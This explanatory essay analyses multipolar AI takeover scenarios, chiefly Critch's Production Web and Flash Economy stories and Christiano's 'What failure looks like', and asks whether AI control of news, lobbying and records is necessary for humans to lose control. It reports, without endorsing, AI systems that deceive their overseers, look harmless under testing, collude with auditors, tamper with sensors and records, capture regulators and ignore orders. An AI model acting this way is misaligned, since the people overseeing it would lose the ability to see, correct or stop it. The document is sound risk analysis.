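# Whether AI systems must control human communication for people to lose control in a world of many competing AIs

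## What loss of control to many AI systems means, and what the dispute is about

In writing on AI risk, a multipolar world is one in which many AI systems, companies or states hold power and none dominates the rest. In a unipolar world, one system, or the company or state behind it, is so far ahead that nobody can check it. Most accounts of AI catastrophe concern the unipolar case, in which a single machine becomes far more capable than its makers and seizes power. In a newer group of accounts, competing companies and governments hand more and more of their work to AI systems, each for ordinary reasons, until people can no longer steer the economy, even though no system has seized power.

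In some of these newer accounts, people see where things are heading and still cannot stop it. In others, AI systems also shape the news, lobby governments or falsify the records people rely on. The dispute is over whether loss of control depends on AI systems doing such things. If it does, honest news, honest records and open debate would protect a society against this whole class of catastrophe; otherwise, a society could keep all three and still lose control.

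### Many systems and no seizure of power

The AI researcher Andrew Critch drew the contrast between unipolar and multipolar worlds in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He told several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine causes it. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sorted the large-scale harms of AI by who is accountable for them, with a separate category for harms for which no one in particular is accountable. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI grows more powerful and more widespread.

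The number of AI systems involved and whether they are hostile are separate questions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes passive damage from adversarial behaviour. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas an AI system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it. His argument allows for many such systems, whose separate bids for power disempower humanity "in aggregate". The accounts at issue here mostly involve many systems with little or no hostility. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving multiple agents. In its pathway, AI systems with general capabilities displace human labour, which leads to people losing their autonomy.

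### What people lose

Common definitions of "loss of control" fit a world of many competing AI systems badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, applies the term to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. If ten thousand companies were each run by an AI system that did exactly what its owner asked, none of those systems would meet the narrower definition, but the public might still have no way to change where the companies were collectively taking it. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the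 paper notes that even a chatbot bypassing a guardrail technically counts.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can put their goals out of reach. Control is also always relative to someone and to some level, so a board of directors may be in full control of its company while the population has lost control of the economy. In the multipolar case, the population's position is what matters, and people have lost control when they can no longer change the course of the systems that decide their future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the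 state. It calls people "disempowered" when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, which is nearly the same condition.

An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report distinguished two kinds of loss of control, a distinction that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* takes up. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. Passive loss of control happens when people delegate decisions, and not only tasks, to AI systems. They do so partly because of competitive pressure, meaning that those who automate less than their rivals lose trade, income or security, and partly because they strongly trust the systems' decisions. Competitive pressure can push people to delegate even when they know exactly what is going on, whereas trust depends on what they believe.

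### Three forms of control of communication

Control of communication is power over what people learn, say to one another or tell their governments. The channels include news outlets and online platforms, but also lobbying, public relations and official records. Official records count because false ones mislead regulators as much as false news misleads voters.

Such power takes three forms. The most obvious is deliberate manipulation, in which an AI system chooses a message because of what the audience will do, or fail to do, about the system or its owner. In one of Critch's stories, automated trading organisations run anonymous news sites and select articles that keep public opinion of the organisations favourable.

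AI systems can also influence people as a by-product of other goals. A system that picks posts to hold attention, or advertisements to sell shoes, has no political aim, but it still affects what millions of people hear about. Kulveit and colleagues point out that recommendation algorithms and A/B testing (showing users different versions and keeping whichever performs better) have already made online content more addictive, and that AI could search for psychological weak points far more efficiently. If entertainment holds attention better than sober reporting on automation, these systems will show people less of that reporting, even though nobody wants to suppress it.

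The remaining form is plain reliance. People ask an AI system for the news or a summary of a company's accounts, and it answers as well as it can. Nobody distorts the answer, but people gradually lose the means or the habit of checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Specialists face a similar problem, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and their own staff may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight.

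In a highly automated economy, people would probably get most of their information through machines. It is debatable whether this reliance amounts to control of communication. If it does, nearly every story of multipolar loss of control includes control of communication, and the claim that such control is necessary becomes almost true by definition. If only deliberate manipulation counts, the claim is much stronger, and a single convincing story without manipulation would be evidence against it.

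### The four steps of course correction

A society can still correct a harmful trend if people notice it, agree that they want to change it, decide how, and enforce the decision. These steps resemble the "control loop" that Chin and colleagues borrow from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Their loop consists of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Whoever runs it must also be able to set goals, which for a group includes being able to come together and choose them.

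Suppose a grocer on a high street starts closing at ten instead of six and wins some customers. The other shops follow, and within a year every shopkeeper works until midnight for about the same takings as before. To undo this, they have to notice that none of them has gained from the late hours. They then have to agree that they want to stop, which requires what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that each must know the others want to stop too, and know that the others know it. They also have to choose a rule, perhaps closing at eight with an exception for the pharmacy, and enforce it, because any shop that breaks the rule gets the whole street's evening trade.

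Things can go wrong at any of these points. A trade newsletter that prints only cheerful sales figures could keep the shopkeepers from noticing. A false rumour that most of them like the new hours could keep them from agreeing. But suppose a supermarket chain opens an all-night branch just outside the town, where the street's rule does not apply. Shops that close at eight will then go out of business even if nobody has deceived the shopkeepers and they are perfectly informed and unanimous.

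The steps must also happen before the point of no return, after which course correction would fail whatever people knew or wanted. If the shopkeepers understand their position only after most of them have sold their leases to the chain, even a full understanding will not help them. So a story in which everyone eventually learns the truth leaves open whether they learned it in time and, if not, what delayed them.

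### What "necessary" can mean

Because correction requires all four steps, the failure of one is enough to prevent it. In symbols, with N, A, D and E for success at noticing, agreeing, deciding and enforcing:

correction = N and A and D and E

failure = not-N or not-A or not-D or not-E

Control of communication would be sufficient for failure if it reliably stopped people from noticing the problem. It would not be necessary, since enforcement might fail instead. It might also be a contributing factor that does damage only in combination with others. For example, the shopkeepers might lose a year because of the cheerful newsletter, and the supermarket might arrive during that year. Or control of communication might be redundant, if the newsletter misleads the shopkeepers but the supermarket would have beaten them anyway.

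In his essay, Critch argues that some processes reach the same end regardless of who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant, for example, will get there even if one member wanders off or a different person takes the lead. If competition between automated companies works like this, shutting down one company that manipulates the news may achieve little, because another will take its place. Any particular manipulator would then be redundant, but manipulation itself could still be necessary for people to lose control.

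People who say that control of communication is "necessary" may mean different things. On the logical reading, every coherent story of multipolar loss of control includes it, where "coherent" means free of contradictions and unexplained leaps. One coherent counterexample would refute this claim, even an improbable one. On the counterfactual reading, AI systems did control communication, people did lose control, and people would have corrected course if communication had stayed free. This claim is about actual events, so a counterexample from an imagined world does not settle it. Testing it requires evidence about how informed publics behave, and the answer may vary from case to case.

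The probabilistic reading is the weakest, and strictly speaking it is not about necessity at all. With L for loss of control and C for control of communication, it amounts to:

P(L | C) > P(L | not C)

The claim is that loss of control is more likely where AI systems control communication than where they do not. If rich automated companies tend both to buy newspapers and to make themselves indispensable, loss of control will go together with control of the press even if the newspapers make no difference. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the companies' economic power fixed and vary only their control of communication.

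Confusing these readings can distort estimates of risk. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is the product of six probabilities. He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised the figure to above 10 per cent. Adding "AI systems control human communication" as a seventh premise could only lower the product or leave it unchanged. That is correct if every route to disempowerment requires such control, but if some routes do not, the longer argument underestimates the danger. Carlsmith himself presents his argument as one version of the worry among several, so the catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises his argument needs is false.

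### The two answers

One answer is that people could lose control even if AI systems do not control human communication. Competitive pressure drives companies and states to automate. Automated companies then trade mainly with one another, in what Critch calls a production web, and people come to depend on them for food, housing and income. By the time people want to stop, stopping would mean destroying what keeps them alive, or fighting those who still depend on it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes people who realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' objectives are at odds with human survival, but cannot shut them down. On this view, people lose control because they cannot enforce a decision to stop. AI systems that manipulate the news may speed the process up or make it harder to resist, but are not necessary for it.

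The rival answer is that people who can see such a loss coming will resist it, so a story in which they fail to correct course has to explain what prevented them from resisting effectively. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people notice economic disempowerment when they cannot find work or afford necessities, but that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing" because culture forms the preferences by which they would judge that they had lost something. He therefore calls culture the entry point of the whole spiral, though he does not claim that no other route exists. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that leading gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, and that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would hold it back. He concludes that the scenarios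 are less plausible as they stand, but those who regard control of communication as necessary can accept his premise and argue that such control explains the missing opposition.

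## Stories in which people see the problem and still cannot stop it

The economic story of losing control is older than today's AI systems. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Alexander then removes the people one at a time. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, business software replaces the chief executive, and an automated investment fund takes over the shares. Finally, the mother disappears too, because the company now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The early replacements all make sense as ways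 to raise profits, and none of them requires deceiving anyone.

Alexander calls the result an "ascended economy", one that has gradually lost all connection to human control. In his smallest example, which has only two companies, one turns steel into mining robots and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. They could keep trading and growing even if no one else wanted either product.

He doubted whether a whole economy could end up like this, because the first companies had to sell to people and raise money from them, and later companies had to serve those first ones. Demand and ownership should therefore both lead back to people eventually. He thought the link could break only by accident, for instance if each company in a chain of a hundred served the next slightly wrongly. He also expected a single superintelligent system to appear before any such economy could form.

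Alexander thought that if it did form, governments would find it nearly impossible to regulate. He imagines a ride-hailing app with no company behind it, which takes payment in Bitcoin and rewards anyone who lends it computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but to end the service it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. Everyone in this example knows what the app is and that the government has banned it, but the government can't enforce the ban.

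### The Production Web, stage by stage

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch credits Alexander with the idea and adds a sequence of events. The first version of his Production Web story (1a) begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers soon let it run their staff directly. At this stage people have no reason to stop it, because it works and they chose to use it.

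The software then spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Competitive pressure keeps people from stopping it, because companies that leave decisions to people fall behind. A chief executive who distrusts the software can still refuse it, but she puts her own company at risk and does not slow the others down.

Next, the most automated companies start trading with one another, because they reply faster and can handle more deals at once. They work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, alongside "precision manufacturing" companies whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without outside input. Within a few years, most of these companies replace all their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Nobody decides to create this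 web of companies, so opponents have no single decision to fight, and the employees who might have raised the alarm have already retired.

Banks run by people are now too slow for the companies, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they relied on. The companies' aims are just as hard to inspect. Critch describes each company as loosely "maximizing production", but it is actually guided by a large and opaque network of parameters, tuned in earlier years for business success. Regulators can see that the companies produce a great deal very cheaply, but cannot work out how. People have trouble noticing the problem at this stage because they lack information, not because they are given false information.

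Meanwhile, the public gets plenty of cheap goods. Members of the companies' own boards begin to wonder whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it, but they cannot tell. The courts offer little help because they judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are worse off, and by that standard the companies have done nothing wrong.

Eventually people realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' objectives are incompatible with their long-term survival. By then, they cannot stop the companies for two separate reasons. The facilities are everywhere and defended well enough to resist an attack, and people rely on them for basic needs, so a successful attack would cut off their own supplies. The companies no longer need to keep people content, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and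 atmospheric oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

### What changes in versions 1b and 1c

Version 1b reverses the order of automation. Coding software comes first and replaces engineers, sometimes up to the chief technology officer. Some companies use it to build programs that negotiate deals for them. Software that makes management decisions arrives later. From the opaque accounts onwards, the story is the same as in 1a, including what prevents people from stopping the problem.

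Version 1c matters more to the dispute, because people in it have better information. Some banks automate to keep up with the companies, and the companies keep using those banks. Regulators demand more regular and detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or decline in importance, a choice they would face even if their regulators understood every report.

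Some people in 1c also try to act, appealing to government officials to shut the production web down and return to an economy centred on people. Governments find no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and "the people depending on them to survive", so they do not shut it down. A family that gets its food and housing from the web has a reason to defend it even if nobody has misled them about where it is heading.

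In Critch's story, however, these appeals come before the collective certainty, when only some people want a shutdown. The governments may fail because a shutdown is already impossible, or because too few citizens support one. If support is too low, it matters a great deal what the other citizens believe and why.

Critch improves the reporting between stories 1a and 1c but keeps the outcome the same. The comparison shows that a story in which better reporting fails to save people can be coherent, which is relevant to the claim that every coherent story must include control of communication. Because Critch chose the outcome himself, the comparison is very weak evidence about what better reporting would achieve in practice.

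### Whether preventing correction is an interchangeable step

Critch wrote several versions of the story to show that the ending does not depend on who carries out which step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. Such a process needs a control loop to keep it on track, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature after someone opens a window. In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure, because slow producers lose business to faster ones, whoever they are. Managers may be replaced before or after engineers, and banks may lose their customers or automate themselves. Governments have to fall behind at some point, but it does not matter when, or which companies outpace them.

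Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, in addition to building AI systems with strong preferences against pushing people aside.

Preventing correction may also be a step that anyone or anything can carry out. Several obstacles prevent it in his stories. In 1a there is no paper trail, in 1c states compete for investment, and in both versions the courts find no harm to consumers and people come to depend on the web. If these obstacles are interchangeable, manipulated news would be just one more obstacle, which might help the process but wouldn't be necessary for it.

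These obstacles are not fully interchangeable, though, because each works for only part of the time. In the early years, people could still live without the web, so dependence cannot yet prevent correction. Opaque accounts can no longer prevent it by the end, when everyone is certain of the danger. The story works only if one obstacle takes effect before another fails, because a gap of even a few years might be enough for people to act.

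Whether a removed obstacle would be replaced depends partly on whether companies profit from replacing it. Automation is hard to stop because when one company declines to automate, a rival makes money by taking its customers. Preventing correction is not profitable in the same direct way, since a company that spends heavily on protecting the whole web from regulation bears the cost alone and shares the benefit with its competitors. The obstacles in 1a and 1c avoid this problem because they are side effects of things that are already profitable. Fast payments leave no trail, low prices win customers, and loose rules bring in investment. Deception would be equally robust only if it were profitable too.

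### The 2025 retelling

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, retells the Production Web with more detail about how people try to stop it. The story starts from existing technology, such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. A steel manufacturer's purchasing software requests prices from hundreds of suppliers. Automated suppliers reply within seconds and the others take hours or days, so within months the manufacturer buys only from automated suppliers. The law requires AI systems to write out their reasoning, and people can read it. But the software places hundreds of orders while managers are still reviewing the first batch, and the data behind each decision becomes harder to understand over time.

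Some executives see the danger and try to bring human approval back. Their competitors close deals in minutes while they take hours, and their shareholders revolt. Several governments also notice that automated companies control most manufacturing, and pass laws requiring human oversight of major business decisions. The companies' management systems respond by announcing plans to relocate, or by turning the companies into decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on software and have no legal home. Other countries offer the companies tax breaks, since they bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. Any country that insists on human oversight faces economic collapse, and its politicians take the blame.

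World leaders then try treaties, which also fail because a country that cheats while the others hold back can capture their markets. In this version, people notice the problem, agree on what they want and, at least in some countries, write it into law long before the end. But they fail to enforce it, first within companies, then within countries and finally between them.

The AI systems' relocation announcements make governments back down because the companies really can leave, so the announcements only resemble control of communication. If the companies left without a word, the country would lose the same jobs and tax revenue, and the next government to consider such a law would see what had happened. By contrast, the effect of a false threat would depend entirely on what officials believed.

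Ordinary people do not revolt, partly because life improves. Houses and food get cheaper, some governments redistribute the gains, and AI systems produce personalised entertainment that people love. Resistance also seems pointless. By the time the pattern is obvious, automated systems run the electrical grid, the water supply and food distribution, and shutting them down would cause immediate collapse. Grey and Segerie add that most legal and political systems have become unmanageable without AI, because AI systems "aggregate and present information".

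This is reliance rather than manipulation, but it makes it harder to tell how well people understand their position. A parliament that learns about the economy through the systems it wants to restrain may vote confidently and still be wrong. However, this reliance appears late in the story, after national laws and treaties have already failed, and people's dependence on the systems for food, water and power would prevent a shutdown even without it.

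### People who accept the outcome

Unlike the earlier stories, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) does not assume that humanity will be more or less united once it understands the danger. Critch estimates a chance of about 35 per cent that people go extinct by losing control of one of the first AGI systems (artificial general intelligence, able to do the full range of human work). He adds a further 50 per cent for "industrial dehumanization", in which people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede control of the Earth to it. He expects industries to automate one after another until they can sustain an economy without people, and thinks pollution, exhausted resources or war would then cause human extinction. These are personal forecasts and are unusually pessimistic.

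The main new element is what Critch calls successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to knowingly tolerate the change and to grow more powerful as it proceeds, until AI systems replace them too. Some of these people care only about their own goals or those of their group, some think humanity deserves to disappear, and some regard AI systems as humanity's children. He bases his estimate for AI developers, more than 1 per cent and perhaps as many as 10, on conversations with hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey, and people who build AI may well differ from everyone else.

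If he is right, a fully informed public could still fail at the second step of correction, because some of its richest members do not want to correct anything. This could happen even if the AI systems were honest and did exactly what their successionist owners asked. It would also explain why companies with human owners would keep pursuing production at the cost of human survival, which is not obvious in the 2021 stories.

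Critch's account leaves a different gap, which is how a minority of 1 to 10 per cent would prevail over everyone else. Their growing wealth might be enough, particularly if the majority depended on companies that the minority controlled. But Critch also expects successionists to steer the economy "both overtly and covertly" and to provide cover for one another. To the extent that they succeed by hiding their aims, their success still depends on other people's ignorance, though people rather than AIs would be doing the hiding.

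Influence over governments is also important to Critch's remedy. He wants humanity to achieve "regulatory capture", which normally means that a regulator serves the industry it should restrain. In his plan, industries that care for people, such as healthcare and education, would keep enough money and political weight to secure rules that protect people. If lobbying can affect humanity's survival in this way, lobbying by industries that serve machines could presumably contribute to humanity's destruction.

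### Whether the stories really leave out control of communication

Versions 1a, 1b and 1c contain no propaganda, captured newspapers or falsified accounts. The production web itself does not seem to need media companies either, because a closed loop of companies that sell to one another has no audience to persuade. Critch's 2021 essay includes a diagram of most of the companies in the web, which he described in the 2024 statement as the minimal set of industries needed to remove people from the economy as both producers and consumers. The 2021 text names industries in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and manufacturing. In 2024 he added mining and freight to the "machine economy", and placed entertainment in the "human economy" with healthcare, agriculture and education. Neither list includes news or advertising.

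In 1a, management software spreads through "nearly every industry", which would normally include newspapers, broadcasters and online platforms. Critch does not describe what these businesses do once software runs them. They might report accurately on the production web, or they might publish whatever holds attention. The story is compatible with either, so although it doesn't mention manipulation, the people in it may not be well informed.

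The text itself describes some influence over information. Within companies, the software manages staff directly and handles their conflicts, so it has considerable power over what employees hear. In 1a, regulators lose sight of the companies because of a payment system the companies chose, and in 1c, regulators see what the companies report. None of this has to be deliberate deception, but it all affects what people can find out. In his post, Alexander also lists regulatory capture, biased science and lawsuits against critics among the things corporations already do, and he expects automated corporations to behave worse.

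Appeasement is the hardest case to classify. Critch writes that the companies eventually have "no further need" to appease people, which implies that they once needed to and that the cheap goods served this purpose. Giving people houses and food so that they will not object is closer to buying their consent than to lying to them. But the gifts also suggest that the companies mean well, and they stop once the companies are safe. If this counts as manipulation, every version contains it. Under a narrower definition that requires a message, 1a and 1c contain no deliberate manipulation.

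### Whether the late realisation has an explanation

In 1a, people become collectively certain there is a problem only after they have lost the power to act on it. Critch writes that this takes so long because auditors cannot trace the companies' transactions, nobody can read the companies' objectives, and people see rising living standards rather than harm. In the 2023 version, Critch and Russell add that the change is too gradual for the characters to notice the turning point. These reasons make it plausible that an honest and attentive public would be slow to reach certainty.

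In these versions, Critch does not explain why concern would spread too slowly. Board members are already worried while the goods are still cheap, and in 1c some citizens already want a shutdown, but collective certainty comes later. In the Flash Economy, a faster variant in the same essay, news sites run by automated organisations help to explain the delay. In the slower versions, most people's comfort and the ambiguous evidence about the companies' objectives might be enough to explain it. Critch assumes that the delay lasts just long enough for dependence to become complete.

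How much this matters depends on what people would have done with an earlier warning. Suppose everyone in 1c had become certain of the danger ten years sooner, when the production web was small and ordinary farms and factories could still feed and house the population. They could then have shut the web down without a civil war. Competition would still have pushed states to loosen their rules, but the countries that did so in 1c wanted growth, and nobody was yet certain that the web would lead to extinction. A government that knew looser rules would lead to its own population's death would have much less to gain from a few years of higher exports. It might still loosen them if its leaders thought other countries would do so anyway, or if successionists had enough influence over those leaders.

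Alexander thought one of the few advantages of an ascended economy was that "at least here we could see it coming", but he was not sure that people would be in much shape to handle it. His post and Critch's 2021 versions make a reasonable case that people who learn the truth too late cannot save themselves. It is harder to say whether people who learned it in time could. Of these stories, only the 2025 retelling addresses that question directly. In it, governments see the problem early, legislate and negotiate, but still lose to competition.

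## Stories in which AI systems also shape what people see and hear

Critch also wrote a version of the Production Web in which automated organisations run news sites. In other stories, AI systems win over regulators, or falsify the records and measurements that people use to check on them. Each kind of influence interferes with a different step of course correction. Influence over public opinion mostly keeps people from agreeing that they want a change. Influence over regulators keeps governments from writing or enforcing rules that voters may already want. Falsified evidence keeps people, including honest journalists and officials, from noticing the problem.

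One can test how much AI influence matters in a story by imagining the story without it and asking whether the people could then have corrected course.

### The Flash Economy

Version 1d of the Production Web, in the second part of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, takes months rather than years to form, and Critch calls it a "flash economy". On day 1, a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency, GasCoin. To encourage people to trade in GasCoin, it also releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which look for profitable deals on the web, negotiate them by email and take a cut in GasCoin. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many of them can predict how human institutions will behave and work out private information about them.

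Communication first appears in the story as a bargaining tool. One DAO secretly sets up and runs anonymous news sites. From about day 90, some of these sites leak true information about companies, chosen to shift the companies' strategic positions and make them more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, and other DAOs are copying the method. Up to this point, the leaks matter only for their effect on companies, not on public opinion.

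Well-connected executives and some government agencies notice how much of the economy the DAOs now influence, but many people don't. Before anyone can organise a response, the DAOs have hired mining and construction companies to build large, well-defended facilities. All the construction begins within the first six months.

The DAOs turn to public opinion in the second half of the year. One that has done well on the stock market buys control of many real estate companies and starts building free solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and later 100,000. Robot-run farms provide free food. House prices fall, and many homeowners receive cars, yachts or new houses so they won't press for regulation. Almost everyone reads news articles that DAOs have selected to make the new economy look good, and people generally feel that humanity has "won the lottery". Some officials are worried, but because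 the DAOs appear beneficial, governments react far more slowly than they would to a pandemic.

Other DAOs subsidise the housing project because it improves the public's view of DAOs in general. Each could have let the others pay, and Critch does not explain why they contribute anyway.

In the second year, a news site announces that a DAO has brokered a deal to rid the world of nuclear weapons. The public celebrates, although lethal drones were used to pressure some of the leaders into agreeing. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and by the time people are certain of the danger, they can no longer stop it.

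The news sites may never publish anything false. Critch describes the leaks as true and the later articles as selected, and the houses and the food are real. Rules against misinformation would therefore do little to stop this kind of influence. Requiring news sites to disclose their owners might do more, because the DAOs depend on anonymity.

Without the news sites, the DAOs would have to win over companies with good deals alone, and people would be more likely to hear early on that anonymous organisations were building fortified plants. But people would still get the free houses, and the homeowners would still get their yachts. The DAOs also arrange the defended facilities before most of the campaign to win over the public. The story would probably end the same way if everything else happened at the same speed, but the leaks are part of the reason it happens so fast. Critch's dates are assumptions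 rather than estimates, and if the DAOs needed five years instead of five months to reach almost every major company, governments might catch up.

### Publicity and status in the 2023 version

The Production Web that Critch and Russell published two years later has no news sites, but its software has broader aims. In the 2021 versions, the companies aimed, loosely, to maximise production. In the later story, the management assistant recommends decisions that are profitable and also bring managers "positive PR and networking opportunities". Once automated, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. The software learned these goals by imitating human business leaders.

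A company that wants status always has a reason to care what people think of it, even if no regulator threatens it. It would presumably pay for advertising, sponsorship and friendly coverage, and would keep most of the benefit of its own good reputation, so the reluctance to pay for the reputation of the whole web would matter less. Thousands of companies, each promoting itself, could together give the public an overly favorable view of automation without any of them intending to.

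However, that is an inference from the companies' aims. Critch and Russell do not describe any publicity the software produces or anybody it misleads. The plot would be the same without the phrases about publicity and status, because the web turns harmful so gradually that people hold back. Favourable publicity could easily make this worse, because while the evidence is ambiguous, the publicity only has to encourage people to keep believing something they already have some reason to believe.

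Critch and Russell attribute the failure in this story to people's inability to agree on "when and how much to slow down or shut down". In version 1c, by contrast, governments could not carry out a shutdown without a civil war. The 2023 ending is also more open. Critch and Russell first write that people are unable to stop the companies, but then describe a best case in which humanity does organise a shutdown and suffers decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine as a result. In the worst case, people go to war with the companies or die out before they can mount a defence. If a shutdown is still possible but would cause terrible hardship, whether people choose it depends heavily on how certain they are of the danger. Control of communication could therefore do more damage in this version than in 1a or 1c, although it plays no part in the plot.

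Critch and Russell mention influence over regulators only in an analogy before the story begins. They point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate it, let alone shut it down, because oil companies have interfered with regulators in many places. They say the same of tobacco, and warn that an AI industry could behave similarly but much faster.

### Getting what can be measured

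In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano treats manipulation as the main mechanism. In the first part of the essay, "You get what you measure", he distinguishes goals that people can measure quickly from goals they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is not enough to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Since machine learning is good at goals that people can measure over short periods, it improves persuasion faster than it improves people's understanding, even if nobody prefers it that way.

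Christiano applies this to whole institutions. Companies pursue profit, and eventually make most of it by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Police forces aim for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, and achieve both by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Legislation is meant to look as if it solves problems, and eventually achieves this by making people less able to perceive them. The same kind of optimisation affects public opinion, regulators and evidence all at once.

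For a while, people recognise these failures, choose better measures and ban the worst practices. Later, the system becomes so complex that fixing it also requires machine learning, which again pursues something measurable. Many ordinary people vaguely sense that something is wrong and demand reform, but their demands are poorly targeted. Educated elites disagree in good faith about whether things are getting worse, since people are getting richer and the new forces look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Critch's characters eventually become certain of the danger, whereas Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when "consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

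Competitive pressure also contributes to the loss of control. Christiano expects that some states may "really put on the brakes", but that they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Without the manipulation, people could see what was happening and agree on well-aimed reforms, but any country that acted alone would still fall behind. The story would then resemble version 1c.

The manipulation in this story is hard to remove, though, because it results from optimising for things people can measure. A version without it would have to assume that people had learned to train AI systems on what they really care about, which would also prevent most of the other failures. In the Flash Economy, by contrast, one could shut down the news sites and leave the rest of the economy running.

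The second part of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They make themselves useful and look harmless while people can still remove them, since this is the best way to gain influence. Tests that reward harmless-looking behaviour only encourage them to look harmless. People may finally lose control without any persuasion, for example if military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it. But the systems reach that position only because people had misleading evidence about them for years.

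### Systems that take over their own sensors

Christiano wrote another story in 2021, about falsified evidence. He imagined a society that handles AI more competently than he expected, with AI systems that are somewhat harder to align, or train to do what people want. The systems run factories, shipping, investment funds and drones. Soon people can judge them only by results, such as dividends, sales and the outcomes of war games, because they can't evaluate the designs and strategies the systems produce.

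Some systems cheat early on. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter despite having no real revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications from it, so that everything looks fine to their commanders. People respond sensibly, and their fixes work for a long time. They add cameras and satellites, audit the auditors, and penalise a system when a later check overturns its results.

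But AI systems also build and maintain the new sensors. Eventually, people can't find out whether a factory makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI system. Some watchdog systems still raise alarms, but people can no longer tell true alarms from false ones and stop reacting to them. In the end, the AI systems corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres that hold the records of their performance, and replace those records with ones that always show good results. The world is now perfect by the measures they learned to satisfy, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

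The systems do this because their training scored them on what the sensors showed, and deceiving people is partly a side effect. Public opinion is comparatively free in this world. Christiano expected people's own AI systems to screen their messages and protect them from most machine-made propaganda. AI-assisted lobbyists persuade some regulators to adopt new policies, but Christiano mentions them only in passing and the plot does not depend on them.

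Christiano argued that an inspection system rewarded for exposing other AI systems would have to explain the danger in terms people could follow, and that in this story nobody could. Competition between AI systems therefore protects people only as long as they can tell which system is right.

If the sensors could not be corrupted, the systems could keep them from showing bad news only by preventing bad events, and the final disaster would not happen in this form. But people have already lost control before the falsified evidence leads to that disaster. While they still understand enough to shut the new factories down, no country dares to do it alone, because a country that did would become militarily irrelevant. Later, people no longer understand enough to know what to shut down.

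Christiano described this kind of irreversibility in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He compared delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. Once they do nearly all the work, people have no other way to get it done, and the new workforce could stop them from reversing the change and would not have to deceive anyone to do so.

### Whether media or lobbying firms belong to the web

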